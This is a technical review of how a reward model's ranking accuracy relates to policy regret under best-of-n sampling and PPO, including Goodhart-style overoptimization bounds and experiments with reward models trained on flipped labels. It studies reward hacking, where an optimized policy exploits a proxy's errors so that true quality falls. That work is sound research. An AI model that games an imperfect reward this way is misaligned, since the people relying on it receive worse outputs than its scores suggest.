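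The normalised drop ratio (NDR) doesn't solve this, even though it doesn't depend on the scale of the gold reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worth 1, all others are worth almost nothing, and the proxy ranks the valuable response last but orders everything else correctly. Its accuracy is 99.8%. The average gold reward is 0.001 for the initial policy, 0.016 for best-of-16 with the gold reward, and almost zero for best-of-16 with the proxy, so the NDR is about −0.07. But using the proxy instead of the gold reward lowers the win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

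To limit the loss of average reward, a proxy has to get the sizes of the rewards roughly right as well as their order. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume a small squared error, the average of (proxy score − gold reward)² over the initial policy's responses. If s is the square root of this error, the average gap between the two scores on the responses best-of-n returns is at most √n·s, because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the initial policy. The bound grows with √n rather than n because squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so a small s leaves less room for a few responses with enormous errors.

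*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest error on any response instead. If the proxy is never off by more than δ, the gold reward of best-of-n's choice is at most 2δ below that of the best response in the same batch. The proxy can underrate the best response by δ and overrate another by δ, but if their gold rewards differ by more than 2δ, the best response still gets the higher proxy score. This limit does not depend on n. The paper's own theorem compares best-of-n with the best possible response, so its bound also depends on how likely the initial policy is to write the top-scoring responses.

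| What is small | Most that best-of-n can lose by using the proxy instead of the gold reward | How the loss is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise error ε (proxy without ties) | nε | win rate |
| Root-mean-square error s | 2√n·s | average gold reward |
| Largest error δ | 2δ | average gold reward |

The strongest guarantee assumes that δ is small, which is the hardest assumption to check. No ordinary test set can show it, because one badly overrated response in a million would make δ large and would almost certainly not be in the test set. An experiment by Aminian and colleagues suggests that large errors matter in practice. They used one strong and one weak reward model to select responses from a small language model, with another language model as the judge. With the weak reward model, results got worse at large n. Choosing randomly among the responses, with higher-scoring ones more likely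 to be picked, reduced the decline.

Another possible starting point is to assume that proxy and gold reward are correlated on the initial policy's behaviour. Under this assumption, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that optimizing the proxy with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence improves the gold reward. This divergence averages the squares of the probability ratios, so it penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more than the KL divergence does. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and still 0.14 for 0.99.

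### Is best-of-n optimal?

Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-n is not the best way to use an imperfect reward model, and a year later Sriraman and Block concluded that it is. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different measures of both the reward model's error and the policy's success.

Huang and colleagues show that when the goal is average reward, the regret of best-of-n can be of order s^(2/3) in the worst case, even with the best choice of n. Another method achieves order s. Ignoring constants and other factors, an s of 0.001 gives a regret of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the other method. The other method makes a response likelier in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeds a threshold, and a separate setting limits how much likelier any response can become. Best-of-n has only n to adjust, and a larger n finds better responses but also lets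 the policy move further into the region where the proxy is unreliable.

Huang and colleagues' bad cases depend on rare responses with unusually large errors. These responses can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate, which is Sriraman and Block's measure, so best-of-n does well by that measure. Huang and colleagues' alternative can have a win rate worse than that of the best top-1/M rule by an arbitrarily large factor. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-n optimal.

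Some earlier claims that best-of-n is optimal use yet another measure. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2024 result that best-of-n gives the best tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites another result, that best-of-n approaches the solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning. These results don't settle this dispute because they concern how efficiently best-of-n optimizes a reward, not what happens if the reward is wrong.

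Sriraman and Block have a good reason to prefer the win rate, because comparisons don't directly measure how much better a response is. The Bradley-Terry model gives score gaps a meaning, but large gaps are very hard to estimate. A response that trails by 10 points should win about one comparison in 22,000, so a normal dataset can't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 15. Sriraman and Block also note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the alternative or needed fewer samples.

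The win rate can also miss rare but serious errors. If one response in a hundred gives dangerous medical advice, replacing it with a merely poor answer might hardly change the win rate, although most people would care a great deal. Neither measure seems right for every purpose. Reporting both takes little extra work with a synthetic gold reward, and a proxy that does well on one and badly on the other probably makes rare but large errors.

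### What the test pairs have to look like

All these limits use the error on the initial policy's own responses, so accuracy on a public benchmark can't simply be put into the formulas.

Sriraman and Block show how a mismatch can weaken the guarantee in a related case, in which the policy is compared with a model other than the initial policy. If that model writes no response more than L times as often as the initial policy does, the nε term grows by a factor of L. The same argument works for test pairs. If the initial policy writes no response more than L times as often as the source of the test responses does, the error on the initial policy's pairs is at most L² times the test error, because each pair contains two responses. With L = 3, a test error of 1% could mean an error of 9%, and then best-of-16 has no guarantee. If the initial policy writes a kind of response that never appears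 in the test, L is infinite and the test accuracy puts no limit on the error.

The same reasoning applies to prompts, except that each pair has only one. If some kind of prompt is K times as common in use as in the test, the error in use may be up to K times as high. The possible loss also depends on how the errors are spread over prompts. If ε is 0.05 on every prompt, best-of-16 can lose up to 80 points. If the proxy is useless on a tenth of prompts (ε = 0.5) and perfect on the rest, the average ε is still 0.05, but the policy can lose at most 10 points because it loses nothing on the other nine tenths.

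The factor of n comes from testing on responses that best-of-n would mostly reject. A test could instead pair the response that best-of-n returns with a fresh one from the initial policy, and the error on those pairs would directly limit the gap between the two win rates. In the example with 5% bad responses, the proxy's accuracy on such pairs is 45% at n = 16, compared with 90.5% on ordinary pairs. But every proxy and every n would need its own test pairs, which is expensive with human judges but easy with a gold model.

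Best-of-n, like the Bradley-Terry model, only compares responses to the same prompt, so a proxy error that shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does no harm. If an otherwise correct proxy scores every answer to coding questions five points too high, its squared error on those questions is 25, but its choices stay the same. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that such a shift doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty either. They remove these shifts by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score over the initial policy's responses, which leaves the gaps between responses unchanged. Anyone applying the squared-error or largest-error limits should first do this to both the proxy and the gold reward. Pairwise error doesn't need this correction if both responses in each pair answer the same prompt.

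## Theory: accuracy and regret when errors are random noise

The limits above hold even for a proxy whose mistakes fall where they do the most damage. If the mistakes are random noise instead, accuracy can determine the regret exactly. Under the simplest such model, best-of-n sampling with a 90% accurate proxy achieves 95% of the possible gain in gold reward, whatever the value of n. Wen and colleagues compared a version of this model with their experiments and found that it fit only partly.

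### Selecting for luck

The model says that the proxy reward r is the gold reward r\* plus noise z:

r = r\* + z.

Across responses to a prompt, the gold reward r\* and the noise z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Their variances are σᵣ² and σ², respectively.

A response can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the noise in its score happens to be high, and the top scorer usually benefits from both. Similarly, the student with the best mark in an exam is probably a strong student who also had a good day, and will tend to do a little worse next time. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They consider it the most fundamental form of Goodhart's law, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

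When the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, responses with a proxy score of c have an average gold reward of c · σᵣ²/(σᵣ² + σ²), a result Wen and colleagues take from Gao and colleagues. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the fraction is one half, so responses with a proxy score 2 points above the mean have an average gold reward only 1 point above the mean. Wen and colleagues use the fraction to compare an optimized policy's average gold reward with its average proxy reward. They call the fraction the "degree of overoptimization", although a value of 1 means there is no overoptimization.

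The fraction is the same at every score, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart of this kind can keep the gold reward below the proxy reward but can't make it fall.

### From accuracy to regret

Wen and colleagues write the accuracy of such a proxy as an integral over x, the gap in gold reward between two responses:

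accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ [1/(σᵣ√π)] · exp(−x²/(4σᵣ²)) · Φ(−x/(√2·σ)) dx.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the Φ term is the probability that noise reverses a gap of size x. Wen and colleagues describe the link between accuracy and their fraction as too complex to solve analytically, and they plot it numerically. But it has a short solution, which their paper doesn't give. Let ρ be the correlation between gold and proxy reward, which in this model is σᵣ/√(σᵣ² + σ²). Their fraction is then ρ², and

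accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

We can see why by plotting each pair of responses as a point, with the gap in gold reward on the horizontal axis and the gap in noise on the vertical axis, each divided by its standard deviation. The points form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction. The gold reward is higher for the first response if the point lies to the right of a vertical line through the centre. The proxy's dividing line is tilted from the vertical by an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The two rewards rank a pair differently only if its point lies in one of the two wedges between the lines, which together contain a fraction θ/180° of the points. If noise and gold reward have the same standard deviation, θ is 45° and the proxy ranks 25% of pairs incorrectly.

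Both this formula and the regret formula below rest on textbook results about normal distributions. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, states the wedge rule in a different setting. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) proves an equivalent formula and cites an 1899 footnote that anticipated it. As a check, applying Simpson's rule to Wen and colleagues' integral with σ = 0.727σᵣ gives an accuracy of 80.0%, the same as the short formula.

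Regret under best-of-n takes one more step. Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Selecting by gold reward raises the average gold reward by σᵣmₙ. Pham also gives the result needed for the proxy: if two quantities are jointly normal, picking the highest of n draws on one raises the other by ρmₙ standard deviations on average. Selecting by proxy reward therefore gains ρσᵣmₙ, and dividing one gain by the other gives

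NDR = ρ,

whatever n is.

| Accuracy | Noise relative to gold reward (σ/σᵣ) | NDR (ρ) | Gold reward as a share of proxy reward (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.08 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. At 70% accuracy, the policy's gold reward is only 35% of its proxy reward, but regret depends on how much of the gain from optimizing the gold reward the policy still achieves, which is 59%.

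The NDR is high because noise mostly reverses pairs with similar gold rewards, where choosing the worse response loses little. At 80% accuracy, the proxy misorders 42% of pairs whose gold rewards differ by 0.2 standard deviations, but only 0.2% of pairs that differ by 3. If it misordered 20% of pairs at every gap, best-of-2 would keep only 60% of the gain. With the actual error rate at each gap, adding up the gains and losses gives 81%, which agrees with the formula.

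Each further gain in accuracy also raises the NDR by less. If ε is the pairwise error, then ρ = cos(πε). For small ε, the share of the gain lost is about 5ε², so halving the error cuts that share to about a quarter. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy raises the NDR by 0.28, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by less than 0.04.

### The same accuracy with other kinds of error

Accuracy measures how many errors a proxy makes but not where they occur, so two proxies with the same accuracy can have very different NDRs. The proxy that 5% of responses fooled had an accuracy of 90.5%. A proxy with the same accuracy whose errors come from random noise has an NDR of 0.96 for every n. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution, the fooled proxy's NDR is 0.47 at n = 4, −0.18 at n = 16 and −0.71 at n = 64. At n = 16, the win rate is about 93% for the noisy proxy and 43% for the fooled one.

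The errors that matter most are among the responses with the highest proxy scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, note that best-of-64 picks a response from the top 1% by proxy score about half the time. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so an accuracy test includes few of these errors.

The shape of the noise distribution determines how unreliable the top scores are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that with normal noise, proxy and gold reward stay positively correlated among the top scorers, although the correlation slowly shrinks as selection gets stricter. With power-law noise, where extreme values are much more common, the correlation can become negative, so that pushing the proxy higher lowers the gold reward. As a rough guide, they suggest that even with an overall correlation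 of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% (about as selective as best-of-7) can be counterproductive.

Gui and colleagues work out where best-of-n ends up as n grows, assuming that gold rewards have an upper and a lower limit and that the noise is independent of them:

- With normal noise, the gold reward keeps rising towards the best possible value.
- With Laplace noise, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below that value.
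- With heavy-tailed noise such as Student's t, it eventually returns to the initial policy's average.

They also simulated all three. With Student's t noise at 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), the gold reward fell before n = 512 at all six correlation levels they tried. A higher correlation delayed and softened the fall but didn't prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must fall later. An experiment therefore can't rule out a decline beyond the largest n it tests.

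Independence is not always necessary when all the variables are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and finds that the gold reward still grows without limit if it varies more than the noise does. The formulas for accuracy and NDR also require only joint normality. They imply that any proxy with more than 50% accuracy improves the policy, and that more selection always improves it further.

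Without joint normality, even normal noise can do harm if it varies more for some responses than for others. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of −1. The proxy's noise has a standard deviation of 1 on good responses and 2 on bad ones. The proxy then ranks a good response above a bad one 81% of the time. But a good response needs noise six standard deviations above average to score 7, while a bad one needs only four, so a score of 7 is about 11,000 times more likely for a bad response. With enough draws, best-of-n almost always returns a bad response.

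This seems a plausible way for a reward model to fail, since responses can be bad in many strange ways that its training data doesn't cover. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, best-of-n sometimes did worse than a random choice, and selection failed even with a proxy ranking accuracy as high as 82.8%. The formula for jointly normal rewards would give an NDR of 0.86 at that accuracy.

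### How real reward models depart from the model

Wen and colleagues tested the prediction on reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels. They plotted accuracy against the ratio of gold to proxy reward under best-of-n and found outliers that the normal model can't explain. As n increased, the gold reward hardly fell with any proxy when the gold model was the one trained without flipped labels, but it clearly declined with nearly all proxies when the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped. Some gold-proxy pairs in the two groups had similar accuracy, so Wen and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone isn't always enough to capture potential overoptimization.

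The outliers are weaker evidence against random noise than the declines are. As with the worst-case limits, regret depends on how the errors are spread over prompts, so proxies with the same accuracy can produce policies with different regret even when the noise is normal on every prompt. Suppose one proxy has 75% accuracy on every prompt, while another is perfect on half the prompts and guesses on the rest. With normal noise and equally variable gold rewards on all prompts, their NDRs are 0.71 and 0.50. If gold rewards vary three times as much on the prompts where the second proxy is perfect, its NDR rises to 0.75.

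Differences in correlation between prompts might also explain why Wen and colleagues' NDRs show no obvious symmetry when the gold and proxy models are swapped. If the correlation were the same on every prompt, the swap would leave the NDR unchanged. When it differs, the swap can change the NDR, because the NDR gives more weight to prompts where the gold model's scores vary more, and these may be different prompts after the swap.

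Wen and colleagues normalized the reward scores before estimating the ratio, which may add to the mismatch. If this gave each model's scores a standard deviation of 1, the ratio should follow ρ rather than ρ², so at 70% accuracy it would be 0.59 instead of 0.35. But this would move all points with a given accuracy by the same amount, so it can't explain why some of them are outliers.

This theory can't explain a gold reward that first rises and then falls. If gold and proxy rewards are jointly normal on every prompt, the gain on each prompt is proportional to mₙ, and so is the average gain. The average can rise with n or fall from the start, but it can't change direction. This is still true if the gold model learned normal noise of its own from its flipped labels, because the rewards remain jointly normal.

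Wen and colleagues suspect the other Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher raises marks without teaching anything. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues saw similar declines and attribute them mainly to the extremal kind, and they thought their models were too weak for the adversarial kind. The extremal explanation seems the most likely for best-of-n, which only selects. But heavy-tailed or uneven noise would produce the same curve, and neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

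Declines may be uncommon at the values of n that developers normally use. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks with checkable answers. They found few failures among the top-scoring responses, and all of these failures were in code generation. They also tried 256 answers per problem on two sets of maths problems. No reward model given both question and answer showed a statistically supported decline. When one of them was given only the answers, its best n on the harder set dropped from 64 to 4, and the share of correct answers fell by 6 percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256.

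Ranking accuracy can, in principle, miss dangerous errors. Gui and colleagues also built a measure designed to find them, which estimates how good the top-scoring responses really are. In their tests, it predicted where a limit on n would help about as well as ranking accuracy did.

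## Experiments with reward models trained on corrupted labels

A proxy's accuracy would determine its normalised drop ratio (NDR) exactly if its errors were normally distributed noise spread evenly over prompts, but would guarantee nothing in best-of-n sampling with large n if the errors fell where they do the most harm. Wen and colleagues measured where trained reward models fall between these extremes. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for the policy-gradient method PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy sometimes produced policies with very different regret.

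### Ten reward models and ten policies

The training data came from eight public preference datasets. Some contain human choices, such as votes from Chatbot Arena, and others contain AI judgements, such as GPT-4's rankings of seven responses to each prompt in Nectar. Wen and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations and removed repeated prompts and very long samples. They also balanced the lengths of the better and worse responses, which makes it harder for a reward model to learn to favour longer responses. This left 112,400 pairs, of which they held back 7,052 for validation.

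They then trained ten reward models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the labels for each. The training loss was the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a small term to regularize the scores. Even the model with no flipped labels learned from imperfect data. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, flipping 15% of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 29%.

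The initial policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wen and colleagues used the 2,733 RewardBench prompts that remained after filtering. They measured accuracy on these prompts with RewardBench's own responses, and used the same prompts to optimize and assess the policies. This favours accuracy as a predictor, because a developer's test prompts rarely match the prompts in use so closely.

They set n to 1,280 for best-of-n. For PPO, they followed Gao and colleagues and set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point. Each reward model served as gold in turn, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs for each method.

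### How well accuracy predicted regret

The last column of this table gives the value to expect if accuracy had nothing to do with NDR:

| Measure of agreement between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO | No relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 | 0 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 | 0.314 |

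The Kendall correlation is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.656 means that the more accurate proxy also had the higher NDR in 83% of pairs. For PPO, the figure is 73%.

This result is much better than the worst-case theory guarantees. With a pairwise error of 20%, the upper bound on the lost win rate, nε, reaches 100 percentage points at n = 5, and Wen and colleagues used n = 1,280. The errors of these reward models evidently don't fall where they would lower the win rate most.

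Even so, Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak in their conference slides. A correlation of 0.75 isn't weak by the usual standards, but the word makes more sense as a description of how precisely accuracy predicts the regret of a single proxy. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is 0.752, so predicting NDR from accuracy gives errors only about a third smaller than predicting the average NDR every time. For PPO, the errors are about a quarter smaller.

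### Picking the best model

Developers usually need only one reward model, so they care most about whether the most accurate proxy also gives the best policy. The mean reciprocal rank measures this and would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best of the nine proxy-trained policies. Choosing the most accurate proxy does better than choosing one at random, which would give 0.314 on average.

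A mean reciprocal rank of 0.633 implies that the most accurate proxy gave the best policy under three to five of the ten gold rewards, not under 63% of them. Wen and colleagues don't report the exact count, but the ten reciprocal ranks must add up to about 6.33. Six first places would make the total at least 6.44, even if the proxy came last out of nine under the other four gold rewards. Two first places would make it at most 6, even if the proxy came second under the other eight. The same reasoning gives one to four for PPO.

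### Similar accuracy, different regret

Wen and colleagues found that NDR varied considerably among proxies of similar accuracy, for both best-of-n and PPO. Sampling error in the measured accuracy explains little of this variation, because the standard error is only 0.8 percentage points with about 2,700 test pairs and a true accuracy of 75%.

Some of the spread is unavoidable in this design because swapping gold and proxy can change the NDR but not the accuracy. The 90 pairs therefore have only 45 accuracy values, and when the two NDRs for one value differ, no formula based on accuracy alone can predict both.

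The effect of heavy selection also depended on the gold model. With proxies of roughly 70% to 80% accuracy, heavy selection clearly lowered the gold reward under one gold model but hardly lowered it under another. In practice, the gold reward is human preference, which a developer can't choose. The developer can only measure a proxy's accuracy against human labels, and this experiment suggests that a wide range of outcomes is possible at a given accuracy.

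### Why PPO is harder to predict

Wen and colleagues attribute the lower correlation for PPO to the method itself. They describe best-of-n as more localized and more stable, so a reward model's errors better predict the results of best-of-n. The claim that best-of-n is more localized fits the theory, because best-of-n limits how much more likely a response can become, and PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit. PPO can therefore move the policy to responses unlike any in the test set, where the proxy's accuracy may be quite different.

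A second possible reason is luck in PPO training. Best-of-n results are averaged over so many samples that luck hardly affects them. A PPO result comes from a training run, and repeating the run might give a better or worse policy. This variation lowers any correlation with the result. If luck accounted for a little over a quarter of the variance in the PPO policies' NDRs, that alone would lower a Pearson correlation of 0.752 to 0.640. Training several policies on each reward model and averaging their results would show how much of the difference is due to luck.

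### Ninety pairs from ten models

Because the 90 pairs reuse the same ten models, the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs. If accuracy and NDR were unrelated, the Spearman correlation from 90 independent pairs would typically be within about 0.11 of zero, compared with 0.35 for a single gold reward and nine proxies. The uncertainty in Wen and colleagues' figures should lie between the two. The positive relationship is probably real for both methods, but the difference between 0.75 and 0.61 could be due to chance.

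Each reward model appears in 18 of the 90 pairs, nine times as gold and nine times as proxy, and so does the policy trained on it. One bad PPO run can therefore distort a fifth of the data. Suppose the initial policy earns a gold reward of 0.2, a proxy-trained policy earns 0.7, and the gold-trained policy should earn 1.0. The NDR should be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If the gold-trained policy earns only 0.8 because its run went badly, the NDR becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the NDRs of the other eight proxies under that gold reward are too high as well. Under the other nine gold rewards, the same policy is the proxy-trained one, and its bad run makes its reward model look worse than it is.

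The error margins that Wen and colleagues give for many of their later comparisons come from redrawing the test set for the same reward models and policies, so they can't show how much the correlation would change with ten new reward models. A simple check would be to leave out one reward model at a time and recalculate the correlation from the remaining 72 pairs. If leaving out a single model lowered it from 0.61 to 0.45, for example, the original figure would deserve little trust.

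### Adding a KL penalty

Most developers who use PPO penalize KL divergence, so Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with penalties from 0 to 0.10. The Spearman correlations, from the smallest penalty to the largest, were 0.484, 0.501, 0.669 and 0.627. Accuracy thus seemed to predict the overall ranking of the policies better when the penalty kept them closer to the initial policy, but it became a worse guide to which reward model was best.

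These two results are compatible because the Spearman correlation depends on all nine ranks and the reciprocal rank on only one. If accuracy ranks nine proxies perfectly, except that the most accurate one produces the third-best policy instead of the best, the Spearman correlation is still 0.95, but the reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.33. A penalty could cause this pattern by making the good policies more alike, so that their order depends mostly on luck while the bad proxies remain easy to recognize.

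The first of the four figures, the correlation without a penalty, is 0.484, but the main PPO experiment found 0.610 in the same nominal setting. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from new training runs or a different test set. The two estimates differ by 0.126, while the whole rise from no penalty to the most favourable one is 0.185. If 0.610 is the right starting point, the rise is only 0.059, which is well within what chance could produce. This experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that a KL penalty makes accuracy more informative.

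A fixed penalty may also affect the ten reward models differently, because flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores. If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, a reward model that learns this exactly puts the two scores 1.39 points apart. Flipping a quarter of the labels reduces that gap to 0.62 points. The same penalty counts for more than twice as much relative to the reward, so the policy moves less and probably gains less. Unless the scores are put on a common scale before training, some of the correlation under a penalty could come from these smaller gaps rather than from mistakes in ranking responses.

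### Varying model size and training data

In one of their experiments without flipped labels, Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These reward models differ in how much they can learn from the same labels, which is more like the differences between the reward models that developers actually choose from. A small model might repeatedly miss a kind of subtle mistake in proofs that a large one detects. Flipped labels, in contrast, don't favor any particular kind of response.

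In the other experiment, the reward models learned from subsets of the training data, with each larger subset containing all of the smaller ones. The correlation between accuracy and NDR was much lower for these models than in the main experiment.

One likely explanation is that the models were too similar. The correlation between two measures tends to be weaker when the things being compared differ little. Height, for example, predicts success in basketball fairly well among the general public but much less well among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall. Reward models trained on different amounts of the same clean data may likewise differ too little for accuracy to separate them, whereas flipping labels is meant to produce models that vary widely in quality.

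To estimate the size of this effect, suppose NDR rises linearly with accuracy, with the same amount of scatter at every accuracy. Halving the spread of the proxies' accuracies would then lower a Pearson correlation of 0.752 to 0.50. For PPO, the correlation would fall from 0.640 to 0.38. These drops would come entirely from the choice of models, since the example keeps the relationship between accuracy and regret the same.

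Developers' hard choice is between several good reward models with similar scores, where the correlation is probably well below 0.75. They rarely need a benchmark to reject a model trained on badly corrupted labels. The kind of error could also matter, since random flips produce something close to the random noise for which accuracy works best. The nested-data result can't separate the effect of the kind of error from that of the range of model quality, because changing the amount of data may change both.

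Studies of independently trained reward models also suggest that the main experiment is a favourable case for accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that accuracy alone may not track the increase in gold reward, and in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with that increase.

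## Experiments on the choice of test prompts and response pairs

Suppose reward model X correctly orders 95% of chat pairs and 65% of math pairs, while reward model Y correctly orders 75% of chat pairs and 85% of math pairs. On a benchmark split evenly between chat and math, both score 80%. But if 90% of the prompts in actual use are math and 10% are chat, X orders 68% of pairs correctly and Y orders 84%.

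Accuracy therefore depends on the contents of the test set. Wen and colleagues kept their ten reward models and policies fixed and varied the test set to see when accuracy best predicted regret. Matching the test prompts to those in use clearly helped for best-of-n but not for PPO. Testing on the policy's own responses didn't consistently help, and testing several responses per prompt helped slightly. The ± figures below show how much the correlations varied between redrawn test sets. They don't include variation from the choice of reward models, so small differences in these tables mean little.

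### Matching the prompts

Wen and colleagues divided the RewardBench prompts into five categories, measured accuracy and the normalised drop ratio (NDR) in each, and correlated every accuracy with every NDR. The table compares accuracy in the same category with the best predictor from any other category:

| NDR measured on | Best-of-n: same category | Best-of-n: best other category | PPO: same category | PPO: best other category |
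|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 (hard chat) | 0.349 | 0.611 (safety) |
| Hard chat | 0.682 | 0.655 (safety) | 0.484 | 0.576 (safety) |
| Code | 0.717 | 0.646 (safety) | 0.527 | 0.459 (safety) |
| Math | 0.610 | 0.343 (hard chat) | 0.145 | 0.313 (safety) |
| Safety | 0.687 | 0.705 (hard chat) | 0.533 | 0.521 (hard chat) |

The effect was largest for math. Under best-of-n, math NDR had a Spearman correlation of 0.610 with math accuracy but only 0.244 with code accuracy. Code accuracy would therefore have been a weak basis for choosing a reward model for math, although both tasks involve careful reasoning.

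Chat and safety are the exceptions for best-of-n, since accuracy on hard chat predicted their NDRs better than their own accuracy did. The difference is tiny for safety but large for ordinary chat, where measurement error may explain it. Measurement error weakens correlations, and the correlations with chat accuracy varied by 0.08 to 0.12 between redrawn test sets, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for code.

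Under PPO, the match between categories disappears. Safety accuracy was the best predictor in four of the five categories, and math accuracy was the worst predictor of math NDR. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompts influence one another during PPO. This is plausible because best-of-n handles each prompt separately, while PPO changes a single set of weights that the policy uses for all prompts. For example, if a reward model overrates long comments in code, the policy might learn to pad its math solutions as well.

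But no category predicted math NDR under PPO well, so the NDR itself may be part of the problem. It becomes unreliable when training on the gold reward brings little improvement, and Wen and colleagues saw more extreme values under PPO than under best-of-n.

GPT-4o also rewrote a growing share of the test prompts, while the prompts used for optimization stayed the same. One version changed the wording but kept the meaning, and the other replaced each prompt with a new one from the same category. The correlation changed less for best-of-n than for PPO, where the Spearman correlation kept falling as the share of rewritten prompts grew.

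This is odd given the category results. If safety accuracy predicts PPO's math results better than math accuracy does, the exact wording of the test prompts shouldn't matter much. A possible explanation is that GPT-4o turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, because both versions of its instructions asked for a new "safe" prompt when the original was safety-related. The test would then have measured safety accuracy much less well, and safety accuracy was the most useful kind for PPO.

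Rewording a prompt can also change how a reward model ranks the same responses. *RMGAP* (2026), a reward model benchmark, scores consistency across paraphrases separately from accuracy, because a model may identify the best response and still rank the others differently when the prompt is reworded.

Other experiments also suggest that a mismatch matters more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues found that some reward models did well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-n but lagged in PPO. These models had started from a different language model than the policy or been trained on different kinds of prompts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted policy-gradient results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2.

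A mismatch in categories is easy to correct if the benchmark reports accuracy for each category. A developer who expects 90% math and 10% chat can weight the two accuracies by those shares, which gives 68% for X and 84% for Y without any new labels. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of prompts that the benchmark lacks.

### Whose responses to test on

A reward model scores only the policy's responses during optimization, so it seems natural to test it on those. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of one language model at a time, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the initial policy. These are the Spearman correlations between accuracy and NDR:

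| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the initial policy) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |
| Original RewardBench responses, from several models | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO. For PPO, their advantage over the original responses was only 0.038, less than the variation between redrawn test sets. Vicuna's responses gave the highest correlation of any single source for best-of-n and the lowest for PPO.

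This isn't evidence against Sriraman and Block's result, which says that the error on pairs from the initial policy limits the regret because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely. The result is only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that a reward model with a smaller error on those pairs will have less regret than the others. At n = 1,280, the limit is also too loose to rule anything out for these reward models.

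Test pairs can also miss the relevant responses even when they come from the right model. Random pairs from the initial policy rarely include the very high-scoring responses that best-of-1,280 sampling selects, or the unusual responses that PPO can shift the policy toward.

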